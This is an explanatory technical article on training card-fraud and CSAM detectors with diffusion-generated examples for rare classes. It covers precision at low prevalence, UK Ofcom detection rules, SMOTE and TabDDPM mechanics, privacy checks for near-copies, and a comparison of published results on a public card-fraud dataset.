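# Training harmful-content detectors on diffusion-generated examples, and keeping the generator from causing the harm

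## Why detectors of rare harms lack training examples

A harmful-content detector is a classifier, a program that scores how likely an item, such as a card payment or an uploaded photograph, is to be harmful. Banks run detectors on payments to stop fraud. Online platforms run them on posts and images to find violence, hate and child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which here covers both photographed and computer-generated material). Developers usually train a detector on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect items that people have sorted into harmful and harmless, and a training algorithm adjusts the detector to make its scores match that sorting as closely as it can.

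Detectors learn best from many examples of both harmful and harmless content, but harmful examples are nearly always rarer, so they are called the minority class. Some developers add artificial examples made with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. These may or may not improve the detector. A generator that can produce realistic harmful content is also a hazard, and if that content is CSAM, producing it is a crime in many countries.

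### 492 frauds in 284,807 payments

Much research on fraud detection uses a single public dataset, which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released. It contains 284,807 payments that a group of European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The share of items that belong to the minority class, here fraudulent payments, is called the prevalence. In this dataset it is about 0.17%, or one payment in 579, and a later public copy, *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), lists the same percentage. Strictly, prevalence refers to the items a detector meets in real use, where the share may differ from that in its training data.

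Accuracy can rank a useless detector above a useful one. Suppose a bank processes 284,315 legitimate payments and 492 fraudulent ones. A detector that never flags anything makes 492 errors, so its accuracy is 99.83%. A detector that finds 400 of the frauds and raises 1,000 false alarms makes 1,092 errors, so its accuracy is only 99.62%, even though most banks would be glad to have it.

Researchers therefore use measures that ignore the mass of harmless items that a detector correctly leaves alone. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, here 400 of 492, or 81%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, here 400 of 1,400, or 29%. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

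F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second detector's F1, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, is 42%. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two values. A detector that flags every payment has perfect recall but a precision of 0.17%. The ordinary average of those values is about 50%, while the F1 is about 0.3%.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. A single F1 figure therefore describes a detector at one threshold, and F1 figures from papers that chose their thresholds differently may not be comparable.

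### What low prevalence does to precision

Consider a detector with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless item in a hundred. Let it process a million items at a prevalence of 0.1%. A thousand of the items are harmful and the detector flags 990 of them. The other 999,000 are harmless and it flags 9,990 of those. Of 10,980 flagged items, 990 are harmful: a precision of 9%. Writing π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general rule is

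precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The same detector, with nothing about it changed, gives very different results as prevalence falls:

| Prevalence | Precision at 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Developers often test on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items because it is easy to assemble. They would report the result in the top row, but a moderator using the detector would see a result like those in the bottom rows. To reach even 50% precision at a prevalence of 0.1%, developers would have to cut the false positive rate tenfold, to about 0.1%.

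### Too small a share, and too few

People often use "class imbalance" to mean two different problems. The first is the ratio of legitimate to harmful examples. A training algorithm typically minimises the average error over all examples, so with 578 legitimate payments for every fraud, the legitimate ones dominate that average. The second is the small number of harmful examples. If the same bank had collected a hundred times as many payments, it would have 49,200 frauds at the same ratio, and the detector would have a far wider variety of fraud to learn from. Reweighting the data can correct for the ratio, but it can't add kinds of fraud that are missing from the 492 examples.

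The small number of frauds also limits how well anyone can measure progress. A researcher who sets aside a fifth of the card data for testing has about 98 frauds to test on, so each one is worth about one percentage point of recall, and a claimed improvement of two points means catching about two more frauds. If the true recall is 80%, chance alone will move the measured figure by up to eight points either way in most such tests.

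Examples are scarce for different reasons, and what a generator could contribute depends on the reason. Card fraud examples are scarce because card fraud is uncommon. The bank can legally keep every case it finds, and customers do much of the labelling when they dispute charges. The bank can collect more cases by waiting, but fraudsters change their methods in the meantime and old cases become less useful.

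Large platforms receive a great deal of violent and hateful material but lack labels for it. Someone has to look at each picture or read each post and classify it, which is slow and often distressing. People also disagree about what counts as hateful, so careful projects pay several labellers to judge the same item. Artificial examples are attractive here because the developer asks for a certain kind of content and so has a label before anyone looks at the output, although someone still has to check that it matches the request.

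Examples of CSAM exist, but most developers are not allowed to hold them, which makes detectors hard to test as well as to train. Ofcom, the British regulator for online services, collected views on how to set minimum accuracy standards for detection tools. Its *Annex 7 summary of consultation responses* includes those of the National Crime Agency, the British police body for serious and organised crime. The agency thought that running every tool on the same datasets, with real CSAM in them, could help build trust in the results, but it asked who could legally supply, check and store such datasets. It also wanted each test set to have a stated ratio of benign to illegal content. As the table above shows, a precision figure is almost useless for judging performance in use without that ratio. The agency also wanted the tests to work on synthetic and partly synthetic images as well as real ones.

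### Known images and unseen ones

Platforms have long had a method for detecting CSAM that needs no training examples, called hash matching. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), from the British government's culture and digital department (DCMS), explains that hash matching compares online content with a database of known illegal material, so a platform can remove a match without anyone having to see it first. Ofcom describes the same technique for intimate images shared without consent. The software converts each harmful image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, stores it, and checks later uploads for the same or similar versions of the image.

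Matching similar pictures requires a perceptual hash. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it would not match a copy saved at a different quality. A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares, records whether each square is brighter than the one beside it, and stores the results as a string of ones and zeros. Resizing or recompressing the picture changes few of those digits. The software counts the digits that differ between two hashes and reports a match when the count is low enough.

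Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* explains that the regulator wants detection automated because many services have too much CSAM for human moderators alone to find and remove quickly enough. But a hash enters the database only after somebody has found the image and confirmed what it is, so a photograph that an abuser took yesterday or an image generated a minute ago has no entry. To find those images, a platform needs a classifier that scores an image by what it shows, which brings the problems of training data and false positives.

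In its *Statement* (2025), the British regulator Ofcom recommends that certain service providers use proactive technology to detect CSAM images that nobody has previously identified. It also extends hash matching for CSAM to more services and makes clear that pornography sites with user uploads should use it. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the measure on unseen images applies to large platforms and covers only content that users share publicly. The *Statement* opened as a consultation in June 2025, and Ofcom concluded it with final decisions on 16 November 2026. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them; DCMS announced that they would go before Parliament on the day of Ofcom's decision.

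The measures Ofcom recommends in its codes are not mandatory in themselves, as the UK government explained in a memorandum on an earlier set of amendments. A provider may use an alternative if it can show that it works equally well, but a provider that follows all the relevant measures counts as having met its legal duty. This gives most large platforms a strong reason to install some sort of classifier.

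Private messages remain largely outside the new rules. Ofcom said the Online Safety Act gives it no power to regulate people's devices, so it cannot order messages to be scanned on a phone before they are encrypted. According to Martin, the revised guidance lets a platform judge a whole encrypted group chat by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a police report supports. Separately, section 121 of the Act allows Ofcom to order a company to search private messages with accredited software. The accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool.

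Ofcom also dropped a proposal that platforms should automatically detect fraud (deceptive content, not fraudulent card payments). It had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images, and plans to consult on other harms in spring 2027. This is a little surprising, because CSAM examples are the hardest for developers to obtain. Even a tool that earns this confidence may have low precision at scale. If a platform received 100 million public images a day, a false positive rate of 1% would mean about a million wrongly flagged images, and a rate of 0.01% would still mean 10,000. The same rules call for permanent bans on adults whom a platform discovers sharing CSAM, so a mistake that survives review can be serious for the user.

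### The standard remedies

Long before diffusion models, researchers handled rare classes with methods that need less computation. One is class weighting, in which the developer multiplies the training penalty for each mistake on a minority example by a constant. For the card data, a weight of 578 would make the frauds count as much in total as the legitimate payments.

Moving the threshold leaves training alone and changes only the decision. If the detector's score p is a true probability, flagging an item is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing it exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, which gives

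flag if p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs €5 and a missed fraud costs €100, the right threshold for flagging fraud is a probability of 4.8%, far below the 50% that many software packages use by default. Leaving that default in place causes some of the apparent failures on imbalanced data.

Random duplication copies minority examples until the classes balance. Copying every fraud 578 times has the same effect on the total training error as a weight of 578, so it adds no information. A flexible model may fit those 492 records very closely and miss the next fraud that looks slightly different. Balancing by duplication or weighting also distorts the detector's scores. A detector trained on a half-and-half mixture scores payments as if half of all payments were fraudulent. In the real data the odds of fraud are 578 times lower, so a score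 of 90% corresponds to a probability of about 1.5%. The paper that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues ask users of the card data to cite is about calibrating probabilities after rebalancing.

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, does create new points. It takes a real minority example x, picks another minority example x′ from among its nearest neighbours, and places a new point somewhere on the straight line between them:

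x_new = x + u(x′ − x), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

If one fraud is €40 at 2 a.m. and another is €200 at 4 a.m., SMOTE with u = 0.25 creates a fraud of €80 at 2:30 a.m., which is plausible. But the line between two frauds may cross a region full of legitimate payments, and then SMOTE adds wrong labels. Interpolation also doesn't suit country codes, which have no halfway point, or photographs, whose pixel-by-pixel average is a double exposure. Variants of SMOTE address some of these faults. Yousefimehr, Ghatee and colleagues (2026), in *Data Balancing Strategies*, analysed 116 studies of SMOTE, its variants and alternative methods, and concluded that the best choice depends on the dataset, the classifier and the measure of success.

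The same survey separates methods that interpolate between existing examples from those that try to learn the distribution the examples came from. Diffusion models are of the second kind. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its training examples step by step, and after training it can turn pure noise into a new example. People hoped it would do better than SMOTE because it could in principle learn the whole shape of the minority class, including curves and separate clusters. An image model already trained on millions of ordinary pictures could also add backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints that the few real examples lack.

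## How a diffusion model makes new records for a rare class

A developer builds a diffusion model for transactions by adding random noise to real records and training a neural network to estimate that noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) sets out the version that most later work uses and tests it on images. *TabDDPM* (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to tables that mix numbers with categories.

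### Adding noise to one fraud

Suppose a bank stores the amount, hour and channel of each payment. The channel can be chip, contactless, online or cash machine. One fraud in its training data is a €200 online payment at 4 a.m.

The developer first puts the two numbers on a common scale. TabDDPM does this with a quantile transform, which ranks each value within its column and converts the rank to a point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If €200 exceeds 93% of the amounts, it becomes 1.5. If 12% of payments happen before 4 a.m., the hour becomes −1.2.

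The noising formula for numbers is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean record, x_t is that record after t steps of noise, and ε is a random draw from the bell curve, with a separate draw for each numeric column. Each step has a small noise level β, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t, so it falls from almost 1 to almost 0. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. At step 207 of that schedule, ᾱ is 0.64 and the formula becomes x_t = 0.8x_0 + 0.6ε. If the draws are −1.0 for the amount and 0.4 for the hour, the record changes from (1.5, −1.2) to (0.6, −0.72). By step 1,000 the multiplier on the original values is about 0.006, so almost nothing of the original fraud record remains.

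The channel needs a different kind of noise because there is nothing halfway between online and contactless. *Argmax Flows and Multinomial Diffusion* (Hoogeboom, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that occasionally replaces a category with a random one. With K categories, the original category has probability ᾱ_t + (1 − ᾱ_t)/K after t steps, and each of the others has probability (1 − ᾱ_t)/K. At step 207, the example's channel has a 73% chance of still being online and a 9% chance of being each of the other three. By the last step, all four channels have a 25% chance.

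### Training the network to predict the noise

The network receives the noisy record and the step number and predicts the noise in each numeric column. Training minimises the average squared error of that prediction over random records, random steps and random noise:

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. If it predicts −0.7 and 0.3 for the example, when the true noise was −1.0 and 0.4, the loss is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The training algorithm then adjusts the network slightly to reduce that error and moves on to other records.

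Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean record, since x_t and ε determine x_0 through the noising formula. The predictions above imply a clean record of about (1.28, −1.13), which puts the amount at the 90th percentile instead of the 93rd. *Generative Modeling with Diffusion* (Le, 2024) suggests that the noise may be easier to predict because its overall distribution is always the same bell curve, however complicated the data are. Early in their experiments, Ho and colleagues got worse samples when they predicted the clean image directly. They also dropped the weights that the theory attaches to different steps. This puts more emphasis on very noisy records, which are harder to restore, and it improved their images.

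For the channel, the same network outputs a probability for each possible clean category. A second loss measures how far the denoising step implied by those probabilities is from the correct one. TabDDPM averages this loss over the categorical columns and adds it to the squared error, so the categorical loss doesn't outweigh the numeric loss just because a table has fifty categorical columns.

### Turning noise into a new record

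To generate a record, the program draws two numbers from the bell curve and picks a channel at random. It then works backwards from step 1,000 to step 1, applying this formula to the numbers each time:

x_(t−1) = [x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

The part in brackets removes a small fraction of the predicted noise. The last term adds fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t, which can be set to √β_t. The program omits this term on the final step. Suppose the program has reached step 207 with an amount of 0.6, and the network predicts noise of −0.7. Removing some of that noise moves the amount only from 0.600 to 0.606, while the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.065, about ten times as much. A single step is therefore mostly random, but over hundreds of steps the small corrections add up because they keep moving the record towards values that are common in the training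 data. Many different clean records could have led to the same noisy one, and the fresh noise lets the program pick among them instead of always moving towards their average.

For the channel, the program multiplies two sets of probabilities. One strongly favours the current channel, since a single noising step rarely changes it, and the other favours the channels to which the network assigns high probability. If the current channel is contactless and the network assigns 70% to online and 10% to each other channel, the chance of switching to online at step 207 is about 0.4%, but the channel could still switch in any of the 206 remaining steps.

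Finally, the program reverses the quantile transform to produce a record, such as an online payment of €170 at 3:40 a.m. This reversal normally interpolates between real values, so no generated amount can exceed the largest one in the training data. If a bank expects fraudsters to try larger sums than before, this generator would not produce examples of them.

Researchers usually compare diffusion with two older generators, CTGAN and TVAE, which *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019) introduced. CTGAN trains two networks against each other, one that produces records and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones. TVAE is an autoencoder, which learns to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild them. It makes new records by decoding random numbers.

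### What makes tables difficult

Payment amounts are heavily skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. A quantile transform removes the skew but discards much of the information about how far apart the largest payments are. Talha, Liu and Paul (2026), in *Usefulness of Quantile-Aware Diffusion Modeling for Highly Imbalanced Tabular Data*, instead subtract the median, divide by the range of the middle half of the values, and set any result below −10 or above 10 to the nearest limit. This keeps the relative spacing of ordinary values, but all amounts beyond the same limit become identical.

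Multinomial diffusion is one way to handle categorical columns. *TabRep* (2025) instead encodes each category as continuous values, so that a single process can handle the whole row. The public card data can't show which method works better for fraud, because it has no categorical columns. Of its 30 input columns, 28 are principal components, which mix the bank's original columns to hide customers' details. The other two are the amount and the time.

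Links between columns are harder to preserve. TabDDPM adds noise to every column independently, so the noising formula doesn't keep a currency matched to its country. The network has to learn such links from the data, which it can do because it receives all the columns together. *TabSCM* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generators break them. In a census dataset that gives each person's education both as a word and as a number, the two always agree. They disagreed in 55% of the rows generated by CTGAN but only 0.4% of those generated by TabDDPM. TabDDPM did much worse on a table of loan applicants, where 29% of its rows showed more years of work than the person's age would normally allow, compared with 8% of the real rows. A detector trained on records like these could learn to spot impossible combinations instead of fraud.

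The generator also has few frauds to learn from, about 394 if a developer trains on 80% of the card data. The program can add noise to these records in endless ways, but every training example still comes from the same 394. A network flexible enough to fit them perfectly would memorise them, turning noise back into those records. The settings are also hard to choose. Kotelnikov and colleagues found that settings such as the network's size and learning rate strongly affect the results, and they tried 50 combinations for each dataset. Talha and colleagues also ran 50 trials, and judged each one by how well a detector did on a validation set with only about 49 frauds, so luck may partly explain which settings scored best.

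### Training on frauds alone or on every payment

Developers can train the generator on fraudulent payments alone, or on all payments with the class as an extra input. TabDDPM takes the second approach. It converts the label, fraud or legitimate, into a learned list of numbers and adds this list to the network's internal representation of the noisy record. The network's prediction becomes ε_θ(x_t, t, y), where y is the class. To generate fraud records, the program sets y to fraud at every step. Talha and colleagues attach the label to the record as extra columns, for much the same purpose.

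Conditioning on the class label lets the network learn from legitimate payments what all payments have in common. It might learn from them that cash machines give out round amounts, and would then need the frauds only to learn how fraud differs. But only one row in 579 is a fraud, so a random training batch of 512 rows, the size Talha and colleagues chose, contains 0.9 frauds on average, and about four batches in ten contain none. The network can therefore achieve a low average loss while nearly ignoring the label. It would then generate ordinary payments labelled as fraud, and training the detector on them would teach it to flag honest customers.

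A generator trained only on frauds can't neglect them in favour of legitimate payments. Le trained one this way on the card data, and on a two-dimensional map the generated frauds mostly overlapped the real ones. But the network must learn everything about payments from a few hundred examples, and it has no information about legitimate payments, so it can't avoid producing records that look like them. Kuo and Motsch (2026), in *EmDT*, also trained only on frauds, but they suggest using both classes in future to keep generated frauds from drifting towards legitimate payments.

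Neither they nor Talha and colleagues trained the same network both ways, so their papers don't settle which design is better. Conditioning seems most promising when frauds differ from ordinary payments in only a few columns, because the network can then learn the other columns from the larger class of ordinary payments too.

### Recent variants

Quantile-TabDDPM, which Talha and colleagues published in October 2026, changes only the loss. It adds a quantile loss, also known as a pinball loss, to the squared error:

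extra loss = τ(ε − ε̂) if the prediction ε̂ is too low, or (1 − τ)(ε̂ − ε) if it is too high

Tuning gave τ = 0.75 and a weight of 0.24 for the extra term, the quantile loss. A prediction that is too low by 1 then has a total loss of 1.18, and one that is too high by 1 has a total loss of 1.06. The extra term may help in practice, but probably not because it singles out rare frauds. It applies to legitimate payments and frauds alike, and it acts on the noise, not the amounts. The stated reason for adding it is that squared error is sensitive to outliers and neglects rare patterns, whereas the quantile loss grows only in proportion to the error. This is not entirely convincing, because the squared error is still there at full weight, so large errors still dominate.

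EmDT changes both the network and the data it trains on. Kuo and Motsch projected the frauds onto a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar records close together, and saw three separate groups. They train one diffusion model per group and generate records from each in proportion to the group's size. SMOTE tends to create records that fall between different kinds of fraud, and training separate models should prevent this. But each model has even fewer examples to learn from, because the training set has only about 295 frauds, or fewer than 100 per group on average. UMAP can also make groups look more distinct than they are, so the three clusters may not be three real types of fraud.

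Each EmDT model replaces TabDDPM's simpler network with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It first turns every column into a list of numbers by multiplying the column's value by a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that identifies the column. An attention layer then computes, for every pair of columns, how much one should influence the prediction for the other, so the network can represent links between columns directly. The two projects also differ in how many frauds they generate. Kuo and Motsch add about 295, which doubles the number of frauds. Talha and colleagues add roughly 24,900, or 63 for every real one, so that frauds make up 10% of the training data.

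Ihsan, Rafi and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Predictive Performance on Tabular Data through Data Augmentation*, replace the neural denoiser with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Trees of this kind often beat neural networks on tables. They don't fit into a GAN or an autoencoder, which train two linked networks by passing gradients through both, but a diffusion model needs only one predictor. The method builds on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It draws a straight line from a real value x_0 to a noise value x_1,

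x(t) = (1 − t)x_0 + t·x_1

and trains the trees to predict the direction x_1 − x_0 from a point along the way. For an amount of 1.5 and noise of −1.0, the halfway point is 0.25 and the correct answer is −2.5. To generate a record, the program starts at noise and follows the predicted directions backwards.

All of this happens in a compressed version of the minority class, which reduces computation. PCAForest compresses the columns into enough principal components to retain 95% of the variation. EmbedForest uses an autoencoder, and AttentionForest uses an autoencoder built from transformers. PCAForest probably gains little on the card data, because 28 of the columns are already uncorrelated principal components, which leaves almost nothing to compress.

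TabSCM (Jacob and colleagues, April 2026) departs furthest from the original method. It first estimates which columns cause which others, then generates causes before their effects. For a payment, the order might be country, then currency, then amount. It draws columns without causes directly from their observed distribution. Each later numeric column has its own small diffusion model, which receives only the values of that column's direct causes, while boosted trees choose the categories. In the generated records, the two education columns always matched, and 7.4% of applicants had too much work experience, close to the real 7.6%. Training on 201,600 loan applications took 17 minutes, compared with 32 for TabDDPM and about 33 hours for TabDiff, another diffusion model.

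A wrong causal graph would leave out real links, however, and the theory assumes that no hidden factor influences several columns at once. Fraud seems likely to violate this assumption because a criminal's plan, which the bank never records, can determine the amount, hour and merchant together. Jacob and colleagues tested TabSCM as an oversampling method only at ratios of up to 10 to 1, far below the card data's 578 to 1.

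### Checking for near-copies

A generator that returns its training frauds with a few digits changed is of little more use than random duplication, and it may expose the customers behind those records. The usual check is the distance to closest record (DCR), the distance from a record x to its nearest neighbour in a dataset D:

DCR(x, D) = the smallest d(x, x′) over all records x′ in D

A generated fraud record is an exact copy if its distance to the closest training record (DCR) is zero. Researchers choose their own distance measure, and many report the average DCR over all generated rows, which is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the columns. On the card data, Ihsan and colleagues report a DCR of 4,655 for CTGAN, 143 for SMOTE and 5 for PCAForest. PCAForest works with standardised, compressed columns, while distances in the original data can be very large because one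 column counts seconds over two days. Its low figure therefore probably doesn't mean that it copies more than SMOTE.

A high DCR can also mean that the model has failed, because nonsensical rows don't closely match real ones. On a table of Californian housing districts, Jacob and colleagues measured a DCR of 2.96 for TabDDPM and 0.11 for TabSCM. The higher score would suggest that TabDDPM was far safer, but it had failed to learn the dataset, and 99.9% of its rows had coordinates outside California.

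One way to solve part of this problem is to compare how far generated records lie from the training data and from real records that the generator never received. Kuo and Motsch report the share of generated frauds that lie closer to the training set than to the test set, where about 50% is ideal. SMOTE scored 69%, as expected, because it places points between training records. TabDDPM scored 58% and EmDT 56%. The 50% benchmark assumes that the two sets are the same size. With three times as many training records as test records, even a perfect generator would score about 75%, because there are more training records to be near. *CoRTeC* (2026) avoids this by drawing a random sample of the training set that is the same size as the test set. Kuo and Motsch split their training and test data 60 to 20 and don't state whether they corrected for this.

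A few exact copies also barely change the average. If 100 of 24,900 generated frauds were exact copies and the rest had an average DCR of 1, the overall average would still be 0.996. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) therefore also reports the share of generated records that nearly match a real one, although its distances leave out categorical columns. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) instead measures the distance from each real record to the nearest generated one and uses percentiles, because usually only a few training records are at risk. Isolated records are thought to be the most exposed, and *ReMIA* (2026) picks them as its worst case. In fraud data, those would be the unusual frauds that a bank most wants more examples of.

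Even a careful DCR check can miss leaks. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) notes that critics say similarity-based checks underestimate privacy risk. A stricter test is a membership inference attack, in which a tester tries to work out from the generated data whether a particular record was in the training set. *CoRTeC* runs four such attacks alongside its distance checks. It also includes a deliberately leaky dataset, with real training rows passed off as generated ones, to confirm that the attacks can detect a leak.

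## What added records do to a fraud detector

Adding generated frauds to the training data changes a detector in two ways. It raises the share of fraud in the data, which pushes all the detector's scores up by an amount that a developer can calculate in advance. It may also change the order of the scores, so that some frauds overtake legitimate payments. Only a better order helps the detector tell fraud from legitimate payments, because lowering the threshold has the same effect as raising every score. Most published results don't separate the two effects.

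### How far the scores move

Let p₁(x) stand for how common a record x is among frauds, and p₀(x) for how common it is among legitimate payments. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds that x is a fraud = π / (1 − π) × p₁(x) / p₀(x)

where π is the prevalence. The first factor is the odds of fraud before anyone looks at the record, and the other is the evidence in the record itself. Adding realistic frauds to the training data leaves the evidence alone but replaces π with a larger share, π′. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

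log-odds in the training data = true log-odds + ln[π′ / (1 − π′)] − ln[π / (1 − π)]

A detector that fits its training data well will therefore give every payment a score s that is too high by the same amount on the log-odds scale. To recover the true probability p, the developer reverses the shift:

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × [π / (1 − π)] / [π′ / (1 − π′)]

Balancing the card data multiplies the fraud odds implied by every score by 578, which adds 6.36 to the log-odds. A payment whose true fraud probability is the average 0.17% now scores 0.5. If the bank flags everything above 0.5, it flags every payment with an above-average fraud probability.

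The 90:10 mix that Talha and colleagues used, which would take about 31,100 generated frauds on the full dataset, multiplies the odds by 64.

| Frauds in the training data | Odds multiplied by | True probability of fraud at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real frauds only | 1 | 50% |
| 1 generated fraud per real one | 2 | 33% |
| 63 per real one (a 90:10 mix) | 64 | 1.5% |
| 577 per real one (balanced) | 578 | 0.17% |

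The bank in the earlier example should flag any payment with a fraud probability above 4.8%. If its detector is trained only on real data, a threshold of 0.5 flags far too few payments. With a 90:10 mix, 0.5 flags too many, and the right threshold is 0.76. Adding nineteen generated frauds per real one would make 0.5 exactly right. But the bank could get the same result without a generator by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.048.

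Real detectors follow the formula only roughly. Decision trees may choose different cut-offs when the class shares change, and many detectors produce scores that aren't accurate probabilities. Still, the shift implies that a developer who adds frauds and keeps the same threshold should expect higher recall and lower precision.

### Why generated frauds carry no new information

The formula assumes that generated frauds follow the same pattern as real ones. Suppose instead that the generator produces records with a density q(x), and that the developer adds k of them for each real fraud. The number of training frauds near x is then proportional to p₁(x) + k·q(x), so the odds rise by a factor of

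1 + k × q(x) / p₁(x)

If q equals p₁ everywhere, this factor is 1 + k for every payment, and the order of the scores stays the same. The order changes only where the generator gets the pattern of fraud wrong. With 63 generated frauds per real one, a type of fraud that the generator produces at a tenth of its real frequency has a factor of about 7 instead of 64, so it ranks lower relative to other frauds. A type of record that it produces ten times too often has a factor of 631, so honest customers whose payments resemble those records will trigger more alarms.

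With unlimited real data, generated frauds could therefore only make the detector worse. A detector trained on 394 real frauds has errors of its own, and the generator's errors might happen to offset them. But the generator learns from the same 394 frauds, which it combines with random numbers to produce 24,900 records. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that this processing cannot add information about fraud in general. A generator trained on both classes also uses the legitimate payments, but the detector already has those.

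Any gain beyond a change of threshold must therefore come from assumptions built into the generator. SMOTE assumes that a point between two similar frauds is also a fraud. A neural network tends to learn smooth patterns, and EmDT adds the assumption that fraud comes in three clusters. Such assumptions can help detectors that use decision trees, which divide the data at sharp cut-offs. With so few frauds, many of those cut-offs depend on a handful of records, and plausible extra frauds could make them less erratic. Using simpler trees or averaging over more trees could also do this, and both are much easier to try. A generator that has learned from another bank's frauds is an important exception, because it can add information that the detector never had.

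In two studies, adding more generated records barely improved fraud detection, which suggests that generated frauds are less informative than real ones. Ihsan and colleagues varied the number of generated frauds from 25% to 300% of the number of real frauds in the card data, and recall hardly changed. With a random forest, a detector that averages the votes of many decision trees, recall rose from 0.77 to 0.79 for SMOTE and from 0.84 to 0.85 for AttentionForest, their method with a transformer autoencoder. Qian, Hardoon and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation*. They used a simpler generator, which draws random transactions from the regions that a random forest has marked out, and trained a detector only on the generated records. Using ten times as many records raised the AUC, the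 chance that a random fraud scores higher than a random legitimate payment, from 0.641 to 0.645.

### What would show a real gain

A developer who wants to know whether a generator has improved the order of the scores needs to compare it with:

- the same detector trained on real data alone, with its threshold tuned on a validation set
- the same detector with class weights or duplicated frauds, which cause the same shift without any new records
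- SMOTE with the same number of added frauds, since it is so much cheaper

Every method should get the same number of tuning trials, and the test data should contain only real payments, with fraud at its actual rate. The developer can then compare the methods' precision at equal recall, or draw their precision-recall curves, which plot precision against recall at every threshold. A uniform shift in a detector's log-odds does not change its curve.

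None of the studies below meets all these conditions, but some of their comparisons are still useful. Two generators that add the same number of fraud records should shift the detector's scores by about the same amount, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with a detector that was trained without added records and kept its default threshold.

### Results on the card data

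The following table converts the precision and recall published in three studies into counts of payments, rounded to whole numbers. The F1 values are calculated from the same precision and recall. XGBoost and CatBoost are both detectors built from boosted decision trees.

| Study and detector | Source of added frauds | Frauds caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le, XGBoost | None | 81 of 98 | 10 | 0.857 |
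| | Diffusion | 83 of 98 | 12 | 0.860 |
| Le, random forest | None | 80 of 98 | 4 | 0.879 |
| | Diffusion | 86 of 98 | 9 | 0.891 |
| Kuo and Motsch, XGBoost, average of 10 runs | None | 73 of 98 | 11 | 0.800 |
| | TabDDPM | 75 of 98 | 11 | 0.816 |
| | SMOTE | 77 of 98 | 9 | 0.834 |
| | EmDT | 78 of 98 | 7 | 0.849 |
| Talha and colleagues, CatBoost | TabDDPM | 40 of 47 | 10 | 0.825 |
| | SMOTE | 41 of 49 | 5 | 0.863 |
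| | Quantile-TabDDPM | 40 of 47 | 1 | 0.909 |

Le's results look like the effect of a lower threshold. Both detectors caught more frauds and raised more false alarms, and F1 barely changed. The random forest caught six more frauds and raised five more false alarms among about 57,000 test payments. At €100 per missed fraud and €5 per false alarm, that would save €575. But lowering the original detector's threshold, which Le didn't try, might have caught the same six frauds.

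The gain of six detected frauds may also be luck. If the new random forest caught six extra frauds and lost none, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it caught twelve new ones and lost six old ones, the probability rises to about 24%. The published totals fit both cases. Researchers could settle such questions by listing which test frauds each detector caught.

Kuo and Motsch offer better evidence of a real gain. With EmDT, precision rose from 0.868 to 0.916 and recall from 0.743 to 0.791, whereas a lower threshold would normally have reduced precision. They also added only one generated fraud per real one, so the shift in the scores was small. Training a separate model for each cluster seems to matter, because F1 fell from 0.849 to 0.829, slightly below SMOTE, when they trained a single model on all frauds.

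EmDT beat SMOTE only narrowly, however. The detector trained with EmDT's records caught on average less than one more fraud per run and raised about two fewer false alarms, and the F1 scores varied between runs by more than the difference between the two methods' averages. Kuo and Motsch tuned EmDT's settings but left TabDDPM's at their defaults, even though TabDDPM's results depend heavily on them. Its worse performance than SMOTE may therefore be weak evidence about diffusion models in general.

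The EmDT study also started from a low baseline. Without added frauds, XGBoost scored 0.800 in that study and 0.857 in Le's, which used the same dataset and came from the same university. That difference is larger than the whole gain from EmDT, and Le's random forest beat the best EmDT result without any generated data. The two studies split the data differently and may have used different detector settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that choosing and tuning the detector can matter more than adding frauds.

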